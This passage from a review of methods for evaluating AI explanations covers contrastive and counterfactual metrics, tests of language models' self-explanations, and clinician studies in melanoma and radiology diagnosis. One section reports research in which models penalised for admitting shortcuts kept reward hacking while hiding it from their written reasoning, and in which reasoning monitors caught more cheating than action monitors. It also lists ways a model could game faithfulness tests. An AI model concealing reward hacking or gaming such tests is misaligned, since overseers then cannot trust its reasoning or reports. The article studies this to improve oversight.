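Here P(i) is word i's share of the total importance in the explanation for one class, and Q(i) is its share in the explanation for another. They treat a higher value as better. They tested five explainers on five language models with between 14.5 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and tweets as positive, negative or neutral.

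Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network to the words, had the highest contrastivity in eight of the ten combinations of model and dataset. These are the results for the largest model on film reviews:

| Explainer | Contrastivity (higher is better) | Change after small edits (lower is better) | Agreement with human reasons (higher is better) |
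|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.94 | 0.912 | 0.20 |
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.009 | 0.97 |
| SHAP | 0.54 | 0.214 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.441 | 0.37 |
| Attention weights | 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.07 |

LRP was the most contrastive explainer but also by far the least stable. An explainer whose numbers change a lot after any small edit will probably also give different numbers for different classes, so LRP's high score could partly be noise. The low agreement with human reasons doesn't settle this, since it measures plausibility. A better check would be to compare the divergence between classes with the divergence between two slightly edited copies of the same text, explained for the same class. Only the amount by which the first exceeds the second could count as contrast.

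The formula also needs positive shares that add up to 1, but most attributions include negative numbers. Mersha and colleagues don't explain in their description of the metric how they converted attributions into shares, and the choice can change the result a lot. In the diagnosis example, ignoring the signs gives a divergence of 0.44, or 0.52 if heart failure comes first in the formula. Setting negative numbers to zero makes the divergence infinite, because fever then has a share in the pneumonia explanation and none in the heart failure one.

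A large divergence is therefore not evidence of a better explanation. It can come from noise or from how signs are handled, and a perfectly accurate explainer should produce a small divergence whenever the model relies on the same evidence for both classes.

### Isolating what favours the outcome over the foil

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, measure contrast by changing the input and watching how the model's preference between two named outcomes responds. If p stands for the model's probabilities before removing a feature and q for those afterwards, the feature's contrastive effect is

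δ = p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) − q_fact / (q_fact + q_foil)

The measure runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the feature favoured the fact. Suppose the diagnostic model turns its scores into probabilities with the usual softmax formula, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. If we consider only pneumonia and heart failure, pneumonia starts with 52% of the probability.

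| Feature removed | Pneumonia's share afterwards | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Crackles | 0.52 | 0 |
| Ankle swelling | 0.67 | −0.14 |

Comprehensiveness gives a different result for crackles. If asthma is a third possible diagnosis and scores zero with or without crackles, removing crackles lowers the overall probability of pneumonia from 0.42 to 0.39. The probability falls because pneumonia becomes less likely relative to asthma, which the doctor didn't ask about.

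Jacovi and colleagues also apply this idea inside the network. Just before its final step, a classifier holds a list of numbers h about the input, and each outcome has its own list of weights w. They subtract one list of weights from the other to get u = w_fact − w_foil, and keep only the part of h that lies in that direction:

C(h) = (u uᵀ / uᵀu) h

Anything that raises both scores equally disappears from C(h).

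They used the method on a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier research had shown that such models take a shortcut and choose "implies" when the sentences share many words. The effect of shared words on that choice was 0.433 when the foil was "neither", but only 0.006 when the foil was "contradicts". From an ordinary attribution, an auditor would learn that shared words matter, but not that they push the model towards "implies" over "neither" and barely affect its choice between "implies" and "contradicts". The technique for removing a concept such as shared words removes only information that a simple linear test can find, so a value near zero doesn't prove that the model ignored the concept.

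Single pixels in an image mean little to a reader, so Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, divide what an image classifier detects into ten visual concepts per class and attribute the difference between two class scores to them. One concept that an ordinary explanation could present as evidence for "beagle" pushed the model towards "English foxhound". Another was important for "beagle" overall but did little to separate the two breeds, because much of the evidence was that the animal looked like a hound. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two highest-ranked concepts changed the difference in scores more than removing two at random.

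With only two outcomes, the probabilities of fact and foil add up to 1, so δ equals the fall in the probability of the fact, which is comprehensiveness. If we treat the loan's denial score as a probability, removing the high debt ratio gives 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 on both measures. A benchmark for loan decisions that reported both would count the same result twice.

### Checking a counterfactual explanation

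People often confuse contrastive and counterfactual explanations. The first compares two outcomes for the same input, and the second changes the input until the outcome changes. A counterfactual explanation has the advantage that anyone with access to the model can check its main claim by running the model once. Four measures are common, where x is the original case and x′ the changed one:

| Measure | Calculation | Good result |
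|---|---|---|
| Validity | whether the model gives the foil for x′ | yes |
| Proximity | Σ \|xᵢ − x′ᵢ\|, or another distance | low |
| Sparsity | number of features that differ | low |
| Plausibility | likelihood of x′ under a statistical model of the data | high |

*CEL* (2026), a benchmark for counterfactual explanations, reports sparsity as the fraction of features changed, whereas *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports the number changed. Plausibility in this table means that the changed case resembles real ones, not that a reader finds the explanation convincing.

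For the breathless patient, the explanation "without the fever, the model would have chosen heart failure" is valid and changes one feature. But it fails if the person asked why the model didn't choose asthma, so an evaluator must check that the change leads to the diagnosis the person named (the foil), not just to a different one.

The rejected loan applicant needs a score of 0.50 or less:

| Features cleared | New score | Valid | Features changed |
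|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.70 | no | 1 |
| Missed payments | 0.60 | no | 1 |
| Short history | 0.75 | no | 1 |
| Missed payments and short history | 0.60 | no | 2 |
| Debt and missed payments | 0.10 | yes | 2 |
| Debt and short history | 0.30 | yes | 2 |

An explainer that names only one feature would always be wrong for this applicant. The two valid pairs tie on sparsity and, because each feature is a yes or a no, also on proximity.

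Real measurements would break the tie, but the result may depend on the units. Suppose both options lower debt by 10 percentage points of income. The first also clears three missed payments, for a total distance of 13, while the second adds two years of account history, for a total of 12. If the lender records history in months instead, the second total becomes 34 and the first option is closer. According to *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), all the usual metrics except validity and sparsity depend on a choice of distance, and researchers usually fall back on a generic one. Plausibility doesn't solve this either, because many borrowers have a ten-year account history but this applicant can't acquire one by next spring.

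### Doctors who rule out other diagnoses

In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) had eight doctors at two German hospitals each read reports on ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The doctors decided whether the cause was an epileptic seizure, fainting or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has a psychological cause. They wrote their own explanations before seeing any from the AI. Most often, they described the case as typical of the diagnosis, and their next most common approach was to rule out the alternatives. Some did both, as in "typical history, and nothing to suggest anything else".

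The doctors then rated three kinds of AI explanation, each built from a sentence template:

- an attribution, "because of A and B, the patient most likely has X";
- a counterfactual, "if A and B had been different, the patient would most likely have Y";
- an exclusion, "because of A and B, Y can most likely be ruled out".

The doctors rated the attributions highest overall, above the exclusions, even though they often excluded diagnoses themselves. The other two types of explanation scored well below the attributions on plausibility. The doctors gave all three low marks as something they would say to a colleague.

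This is weak evidence against contrastive explanations. When LIME's top features included ones that medical experts had not listed as relevant, the researchers replaced them with ones the experts had listed. This made the attributions less faithful and probably more plausible. All eight doctors agreed on the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases, so there was also little to rule out. In interviews, they wanted to know how reliable the explanations and predictions were, and they objected to getting the same kinds of explanation for every patient, however simple or difficult the case. A doctor rules out fainting when it is a serious possibility, but the template ruled out both alternatives every time. The study measured opinions, not whether any explanation improved a diagnosis.

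### Who chooses the foil

Someone has to decide which alternative an explanation should address. The user can name it, a designer can guess it, or the software can use the model's second choice, which the user may never have considered. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compared several options in an experiment with 628 people. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters, first alone, then with AI advice on 14 cases, then alone again. The table shows how often they were right in the final round, adjusted for how well they did in the first.

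| Explanation during the 14 cases | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| contrast with the choice most people would make | 0.47 |
| contrast with the participant's own choice | 0.43 |
| contrast with a random exercise | 0.41 |
| reasons for the AI's choice only | 0.39 |
| no AI | 0.32 |

Only the contrast with the popular choice taught people significantly more than the one-sided explanation, and its lead over the contrast with a random foil was marginal. Asking participants for their own choice reveals the true foil, but this did no better than predicting the foil, and participants who were asked felt less competent and less in control. The ranking may not carry over to doctors, because researchers built the advice system for the experiment and tested learning over a single session. The results do suggest that a good guess at the foil can be enough when many people make the same mistake.

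Other users may have a different kind of foil in mind. A clinician usually compares the diagnosis with the one she was leaning towards, or with a dangerous one she must not miss. A patient may ask why the sepsis alert went off tonight and not this afternoon, which is a contrast between two times. An auditor may want to know why the model flagged one patient and not another with similar readings. A lawyer's foil is the outcome the client should have had.

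Formulas that compare two outcomes for one input can't answer the patient's or the auditor's question. A feature attribution can, if the evaluator uses the afternoon's readings or the other patient as the reference profile. The same applies to a rejected borrower. Approval is the only possible foil, but the borrower can still ask which approved applicant they are being compared with.

A vendor that chooses its own foils can make almost any explainer look good. Separating a beagle from an aeroplane is easy, and most foils chosen at random from a thousand classes are about as easy. An evaluator should therefore fix the foils before seeing any explanations, and include the pairs that the model or its users most often confuse.

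## Testing explanations that language models write

The metrics described so far mostly need a list of features, and an explanation written in sentences doesn't provide one. Suppose a chatbot tells a doctor, "The patient's breathlessness and swollen ankles point to fluid overload, so heart failure is most likely." To calculate comprehensiveness, an evaluator has to decide what to remove from the input. The swollen ankles are in the patient's record, but "fluid overload" is the chatbot's inference and doesn't appear there. The sentence also contains no numbers, so the evaluator can't calculate infidelity or faithfulness correlation.

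Some of these texts describe another model, like the ones that Musicco and colleagues generated from SHAP values for stroke predictions. Others are *self-explanations*, in which a language model gives reasons for its own answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests based on removing words are unreliable for self-explanations, for several reasons:

- A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a new answer after a removal may be chance.
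- A trivial edit, such as deleting a comma, can change the answer.
- The model may answer from what it learned in training. Some models still predict a text's sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses it.
- The model may refuse to answer if the altered text looks unnatural.

Chance makes the cited reasons look more important than they are, while knowledge from training can make them look less important. But if an explanation cites certain words as the basis for the model's answer, and the model gives the same answer without them, that is some evidence against the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues accept.

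Language models' explanations of their own answers are convincing because developers train the models to write coherent, helpful text and because the models tend to agree with their users. These tendencies make an explanation more plausible without making it more accurate about how the model reached its answer. Ratings of medical answers by clinicians or lay readers therefore can't replace tests on the model itself.

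### Planting a cue

One such test gives the model a reason that the evaluator knows about in advance:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that favours a different answer, such as a note that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the answer that the cue favours.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases admit that the cue played a part.

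Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), when Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched its answer to match a hint, its written reasoning mentioned using the hint only one time in four on average. Newer models may behave differently.

The score needs a correction for chance. Suppose a model switches to the cued answer on 40 of 200 questions when the cue is added, and on 8 of the 200 when the evaluator asks twice without a cue. About 8 of the 40 switches would then have happened without the cue, so a model whose explanations mentioned the cue every time it changed the answer would score about 80%.

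Evaluators also have to decide what counts as an admission. "A colleague suspects pneumonia, and the X-ray supports this" mentions the cue but not that it changed the answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues left planted cues out of their comparison of metrics in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) because the results are sensitive to this decision.

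Failing a test is more informative than passing it. An explanation that omits the influence of a colleague's note is misleading, but one that mentions it may still omit the influence of the patient's age or sex.

### Removing a cited fact

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six language models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question described a patient and offered five possible answers. Each model answered and listed the clinical concepts behind its choice. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question, asked again, and counted the concept as causally necessary if the answer changed.

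In one case, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini chose "low parathyroid hormone", a sign of DiGeorge syndrome, and cited five concepts. Its answer stayed the same without the facial features but changed without the heart defect. Three of the five removals changed the answer, for a score of 0.60.

Across all six models, only 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary in this sense. The rate was lowest for symptoms, at 19.2%, and highest for anatomical findings, at 31.8%. Explanations of correct answers scored lower than explanations of wrong ones (0.212 against 0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that the models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language.

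Another possibility is that the correct answers had more support. No single change gets the loan applicant approved, so an explanation that named all three adverse features would score zero on this test, even though each feature raises the denial score. The same applies to an exam question with several clues to the same diagnosis. This fits the finding that scores were higher on hard questions, which may have fewer redundant clues. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues can distort the score, and suggest removing several concepts together in future work.

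Chance could distort it in the opposite direction. The study reports no control in which the question was repeated with nothing removed, but in a separate experiment the researchers asked each question ten times, so we can roughly estimate how often answers change by chance. If a model gives its most common answer in a share p of runs, two runs will differ with a probability between 1 − p and 1 − p². The last column below applies this range to the published averages, assuming the removal test used the same random settings.

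| Model | Accuracy | Runs giving the most common answer | Removals that changed the answer | Changes expected from asking twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.04–0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.09–0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.08–0.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.08–0.15 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.17–0.31 |
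| OpenBioLLM | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.27–0.47 |

For three of the models, removing a cited concept changed the answer clearly more often than expected by chance. For MiniMax, GLM and OpenBioLLM, chance alone could explain the result. Chance could also help explain why models looked less faithful on questions they answered consistently (a correlation of −0.466), since inconsistent answers change more often whatever the researchers remove.

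In the newborn case, two of the three "necessary" concepts were DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, which are the model's own conclusions. The published summary of the case mentions neither, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. When a single model answered the same question again, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3–13%, so the measure probably counts different wordings of one idea as different concepts. The low overlap between models therefore may not mean that they reached the same diagnoses for different reasons.

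The 23.3% figure shows that a doctor can't assume a cited finding decided the answer, though models may still have used some of the other 76.7%. Bolla and colleagues note that exam questions may not represent real clinical notes, and that their test measures changes in answers, not processes inside the model. A hospital repeating the test should also ask each question again with nothing removed, remove some facts the model didn't cite, and remove related facts together.

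### Predicting what the model will do next

*Simulation* applies the prediction task from Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded tests to new cases. Someone reads the explanation and predicts what the model will do in those cases. Simulation suits free text because the evaluator doesn't need to match each phrase to a part of the input.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a simulation benchmark of 41 scenarios in Crafter, a game where players gather materials, make tools and meet monsters. They trained three game-playing models with different preferences: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Two of these models can take the same action in the same situation for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game isn't enough to explain their actions. In each scenario, a language model answers a question about one of the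 game-playing models, such as why it made a pickaxe or what it plans to do next.

A language model acting as the evaluator then reads the explanation and writes five predictions. Each one specifies a change to the situation and the action the game-playing model will take in response. A program makes each change and runs the game-playing model, and the explanation's score is the share of predictions that come true.

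Kim and colleagues also built a system called FAX, which checks a draft explanation before the user sees it. FAX splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the game-playing model. For example, a draft might claim that the model made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene and run the model again. If the model still makes the pickaxe, FAX deletes or rewrites the claim. If a test is inconclusive, FAX leaves the claim out or marks it as uncertain.

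| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of explainers, with no language model | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without explainers | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model using explainers freely | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Language model using explainers in planned steps | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The same, then reflecting on its draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
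| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Every method with a language model produced fluent text, but only FAX did much better than the raw explainers on faithfulness. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft barely helped. When the evaluator scored both versions of the same drafts, FAX did better than reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios. With checking, each question takes about 38,700 tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes), compared with 14,900 for planned steps without it.

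FAX has an advantage on this benchmark because it checks claims by changing the situation, just as the evaluator does. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare it with another method that had the same number of extra runs but didn't aim them at specific claims. The predictions they test also depend on the explanation, so an explanation with a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that describes a whole strategy. They suggest adding a fixed set of test situations. No people took part, and the same language model wrote the explanations, made the predictions and rated informativeness and fluency.

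The benchmark also shows that simulation is a weaker test on familiar data. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on three tables about diabetes, credit and reoffending, where random guessing would score 0.50. A language model that used no explainers scored 0.74, slightly better than FAX at 0.70. It could probably guess, for instance, that higher glucose would raise a predicted risk of diabetes.

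To check this, they removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the models. FAX scored 0.71 on the new models. The language model without explainers fell to 0.68 according to the paper's text, or 0.60 according to its table.

A hospital could avoid rewarding such guesses by having readers predict the model's behaviour before and after they see an explanation, and counting only the improvement. The test should include cases where the model departs from medical common sense. In the sepsis example, these could be patients whose score rises because someone ordered a lactate test, even though the result was normal.

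Simulation results can also favour self-explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Mayne and colleagues, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which reports that self-explanations help predict model behaviour.

### Training on one faithfulness metric

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and users often treat it as an explanation. Sun and colleagues used the FaithMATE framework to find out whether training a model to do well on one test of its reasoning would improve its results on others.

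| Test | What the evaluator does | Expected result if the reasoning is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | cuts the reasoning short | the original answer becomes less likely |
| Adding a mistake | inserts an error and lets the model continue | the original answer becomes less likely |
| Filler tokens | replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols | the original answer becomes less likely |
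| Paraphrasing | rewords the first part and lets the model continue | the answer stays the same |
| CC-SHAP | compares the input words that influenced the reasoning with those that influenced the answer | the two sets of influences are similar |
| Unlearning | weakens the knowledge behind one step inside the model | the answer changes |

For each question, they sampled several chains of thought and scored them on one metric. They then trained the model either on the highest-scoring chain or to prefer that chain to the lowest-scoring one. They did this for every metric except CC-SHAP, using three open models of 4–8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

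Among the first four tests, training a model on one improved its result on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. Training on the added-mistakes test worsened the paraphrasing result in 8 of 12 comparisons. Sun and colleagues suggest that these two tests conflict, since the first rewards a model for changing its answer when the reasoning changes and the second for keeping its answer the same.

Training on the unlearning test improved the other metrics more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons. But the gains were often small. On one dataset, even the unlearning score itself rose by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

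In one of their examples of such a gain, a model chose "a spa trip" as a good way to improve health but reasoned that a spa might not improve health at all. After training, it chose the same answer and reasoned that a spa offers rest, which is good for health. The new reasoning supports the answer, but this alone doesn't show that the model used that reasoning to choose it. Sun and colleagues don't claim that any of the six metrics is valid, because nobody has a record of the model's true reasoning to compare them with.

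The choice of metric can also affect which explanations people use. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, ranked self-explanations by two faithfulness metrics and gave language models the highest-ranked ones as worked examples. The metrics often disagreed, which changed which explanations the models received and how much the examples helped.

### When training changes what the model admits

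A training target can also make explanations less honest. In October 2026, Google published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* and a longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. Google analysed a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's figures. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour was getting worse.

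This was a small run that wasn't part of any released model, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end. But in a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline.

Other experiments have produced similar results. Naru News describes OpenAI research from 2025 in which penalising a model's written reasoning reduced its cheating but didn't end it, and mentions of cheating disappeared from the reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a training penalty kept the model's outputs close to those of an earlier version. Although this penalty didn't target admissions of cheating, the model learned to cheat while writing as though it were solving the problem.

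A shared benchmark could cause the same problem if developers train on its scores. Each of the main tests has an easy way to cheat:

- *Planted cues:* a model can learn to mention every hint, whether or not it used it. Evaluators should include hints that don't change the answer and count false admissions.
- *Removal:* a model that changes its answer whenever anything is missing would get a perfect score. Evaluators should also remove irrelevant facts, which should leave the answer unchanged.
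- *Simulation:* a model can make a few safe claims and leave out everything difficult. Evaluators should fix some of the test cases in advance and measure how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers.

Developers will adapt to any test they can see, so a benchmark should keep some cases and some kinds of test private. FaithMATE's results give another reason to keep whole tests private, since a gain on the test a developer trained on may not carry over to another. The benchmark should also require developers to report whether their training rewarded or penalised the text of explanations.

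### When a user can check the reasons

Herrewijnen and colleagues defend self-explanations on different grounds. They propose that people evaluate these explanations as arguments instead of as accounts of how the model reached its answer. For instance, a language model could list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. A good argument can help the doctor even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer.

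They also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", which seems to contradict this defence. The two positions are consistent if the doctor relies only on what the explanation claims about the patient. She can examine the swollen ankles and judge whether they suggest heart failure, but her examination can't confirm that the model based its answer on them.

The defence therefore works for people who can check the reasons against something other than the model. A doctor with the patient's record and enough time can do this. So can a lawyer who looks up every case a chatbot cites in a draft argument, or a teacher who compares the reasons for a suggested mark with the student's essay. The defence works much less well for a doctor who has one minute to respond to an alert, or a patient who doesn't know enough to judge a diagnosis.

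Even an expert can check only what the explanation says. If the model chose pneumonia because of a colleague's note, it may still list real symptoms that fit pneumonia, and the doctor could confirm every one without learning about the note. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

The defence fails for a borrower who wants to know why a lender's model rejected their application. The borrower can confirm that the missed payments happened, but not that they affected the decision. A lawyer challenging the decision and an auditor who must report how the model treats applicants have the same problem.

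An auditor can still use an imperfect explanation as a lead. In the OpenAI research that Naru News describes, a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, while a monitor that also read its reasoning caught 95%. But the auditor can't conclude that a model didn't cheat because its reasoning doesn't mention cheating, especially if the model was penalised in training for admitting it.

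## Testing explanations with clinicians and patients

A faithful and stable explanation may still not help the doctor who reads it, so researchers have also tested explanations on clinicians and lay people.

### Isolating the effect of the explanation

A good test compares three conditions: people working alone, people who see the AI's answer, and people who see the answer with its explanation. Without the second condition, a gain from the answer could be mistaken for a gain from the explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) used all three with clinicians who had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. Average accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% with the diagnosis and an explanation. Clinicians made 6.1 points of the 7-point gain before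 they saw any explanation.

The test also needs cases where the AI is wrong. Suppose doctors choose between two diagnoses. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, and doctors follow its right advice in a share r of cases and its wrong advice in a share w, then

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

The table applies this to an invented AI that is right 80% of the time.

| Explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Doctors' accuracy |
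|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85% | 50% | 78% |
| one that makes all advice more persuasive | 90% | 55% | 81% |
| one that helps doctors spot errors | 85% | 35% | 81% |

Both explanations add 3 points, so a test that measured only accuracy would rate them equal. But if the hospital moved the AI to a ward where it was right only 60% of the time, doctors would be 72% accurate with the persuasive explanation and 77% accurate with the other. Evaluators should therefore report r and w separately. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance.

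Agreement with wrong advice is a rough measure of over-reliance, because a doctor might have made the same mistake alone. A comparison group working without AI shows how often that happens. An evaluator can also ask each doctor for a diagnosis before showing the advice, then count how often right and wrong advice changes the diagnosis.

As models improve, these tests get harder to run. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a random set of 20 cases will contain about one error. Evaluators then have to add cases that the AI gets wrong, which makes the doctors' overall accuracy on that set unrealistic. They can correct for this by measuring r and w on the set and putting the AI's real accuracy into the formula.

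### Two melanoma studies with different results

The AI in the 2024 study looked for features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. Its explanation named the features and outlined them on the image. Each clinician judged the same 14 lesions three times, at least two weeks apart, first without the AI, then with its diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. The study was completed by 116 people, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatology trainees.

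The 0.9-point gain from adding the explanation could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34). Clinicians nevertheless rated their confidence about 12% higher and their trust in the AI about 18% higher with the explanation than with the diagnosis alone. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often, 79.5% of the time instead of 77.1%. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but this increase was not statistically significant. If the AI was right on about 81% of the images, as it was on the test set, agreement with its correct advice would have risen from about 80% to 82%. The explanation seems to have made the AI a little more persuasive without helping clinicians spot its errors.

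The trust ratings would not have shown this, because they averaged 6.95 out of 10 when the explanation reported strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 when it did not. When clinician and AI both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if the AI's reasons matched those the clinician had chosen earlier (a correlation of 0.23). Trust therefore partly reflected how plausible the reasons looked. Asking whether people trust an AI more with explanations is less informative than asking whether they trust its right answers more than its wrong ones.

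A year later, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reported a significant gain from explanations. The study tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each, always with AI support. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% with only the AI's diagnosis to 82.7% with the explanation added (P = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 participants, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

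The researchers suggest three reasons for the different result. The new AI was more accurate (86.5% compared with 81%). It showed only its most confident explanation, whereas the earlier one could show several at once. And participants only had to make a diagnosis, without also rating their confidence and trust. Because all three changed together, the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

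The two results may not conflict. The reported P values imply a standard error of about 1 percentage point for each gain, so the difference between 0.9 and 2.8 points could be chance. By the same calculation, a study would need roughly 700 dermatologists reading 16 images each to have a good chance of detecting a 1-point gain. The 25 dermatologists tested in person improved by 2.3 points, which was not significant in such a small group.

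In both studies, the explanation always came last, on images that participants had already seen in the same order, so some of the gain could come from practice or memory. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but their evidence comes from radiology. Giving half the participants the explanation first would have shown whether practice or memory contributed.

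The studies' explanations also differed in faithfulness. In the 2024 study, the AI based its diagnosis on the features it detected, so the features named in the explanation determined the answer. In 2025, the researchers added a separate output for the diagnosis so that the AI could also learn from images without expert labels. This output shared most of the network with the one that named features, but the diagnosis no longer had to depend on the named features. The larger gain therefore came from the explanation with the weaker guarantee of faithfulness, and a trial that measures only doctors' performance would not detect this difference.

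The 2025 study also recorded where dermatologists looked. Without explanations, their eyes stopped on an average of 14.2 points per image when they agreed with the AI's diagnosis and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages rose to 16.7 and 22.7. Explanations therefore seem to have taken extra attention, even when dermatologists already agreed with the AI. Neither study imposed a time limit, so the results may not apply to a doctor who has a minute to respond to a sepsis alert.

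### Radiologists and three formats of advice

Language models can explain the same diagnosis in many ways, and Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format matters in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4, a model now several generations old, in one of three formats:

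- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- a list of the five likeliest diagnoses with a short reason for each;
- a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

Each radiologist saw only one format, so memory and practice could not bias the results in favour of the explanation, as they could in the melanoma studies. Radiologists with the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. The second difference estimates the effect of the explanation itself, but it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

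A problem with this comparison is that the researchers produced each format with a different prompt, and GPT-4's diagnoses changed along with its explanations. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. That is one extra correct answer in 20 cases, which could by itself raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 percentage points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. The step-by-step format still performed best in a statistical model that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But its advantage was no longer significant when they kept only cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with only a diagnosis. The second check excluded the cases where the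 advice differed most, so it may have missed a real effect. A better-controlled experiment would fix one diagnosis for each patient and have the model explain it in every format.

The researchers think the step-by-step format worked because it helped radiologists recognise bad advice. Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 only partly support this. In the table, agreement with the list means agreement with the first diagnosis on it.

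| Format | Diagnosis and explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis and explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the list followed wrong advice far more often than those who saw the steps. But those who saw only a diagnosis rejected wrong advice as often as those who saw the steps. The groups also saw different errors, and some errors are easier to catch than others. GPT-4 was wrong about seven patients in the list format and four in the step-by-step format.

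In the middle column, where a correct diagnosis came with a faulty step-by-step explanation, radiologists still agreed with the diagnosis 94% of the time. This matters for anyone who wants explanations to be checked, because the radiologists may have recognised the diagnosis from the scan and ignored the reasoning. If so, the explanation did no harm, but it wasn't what helped them.

The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors often reason by ruling out other diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about diagnoses that aren't on it. Radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, so a survey would not have shown the differences in how well they performed with each.

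### Explanations that were deliberately wrong

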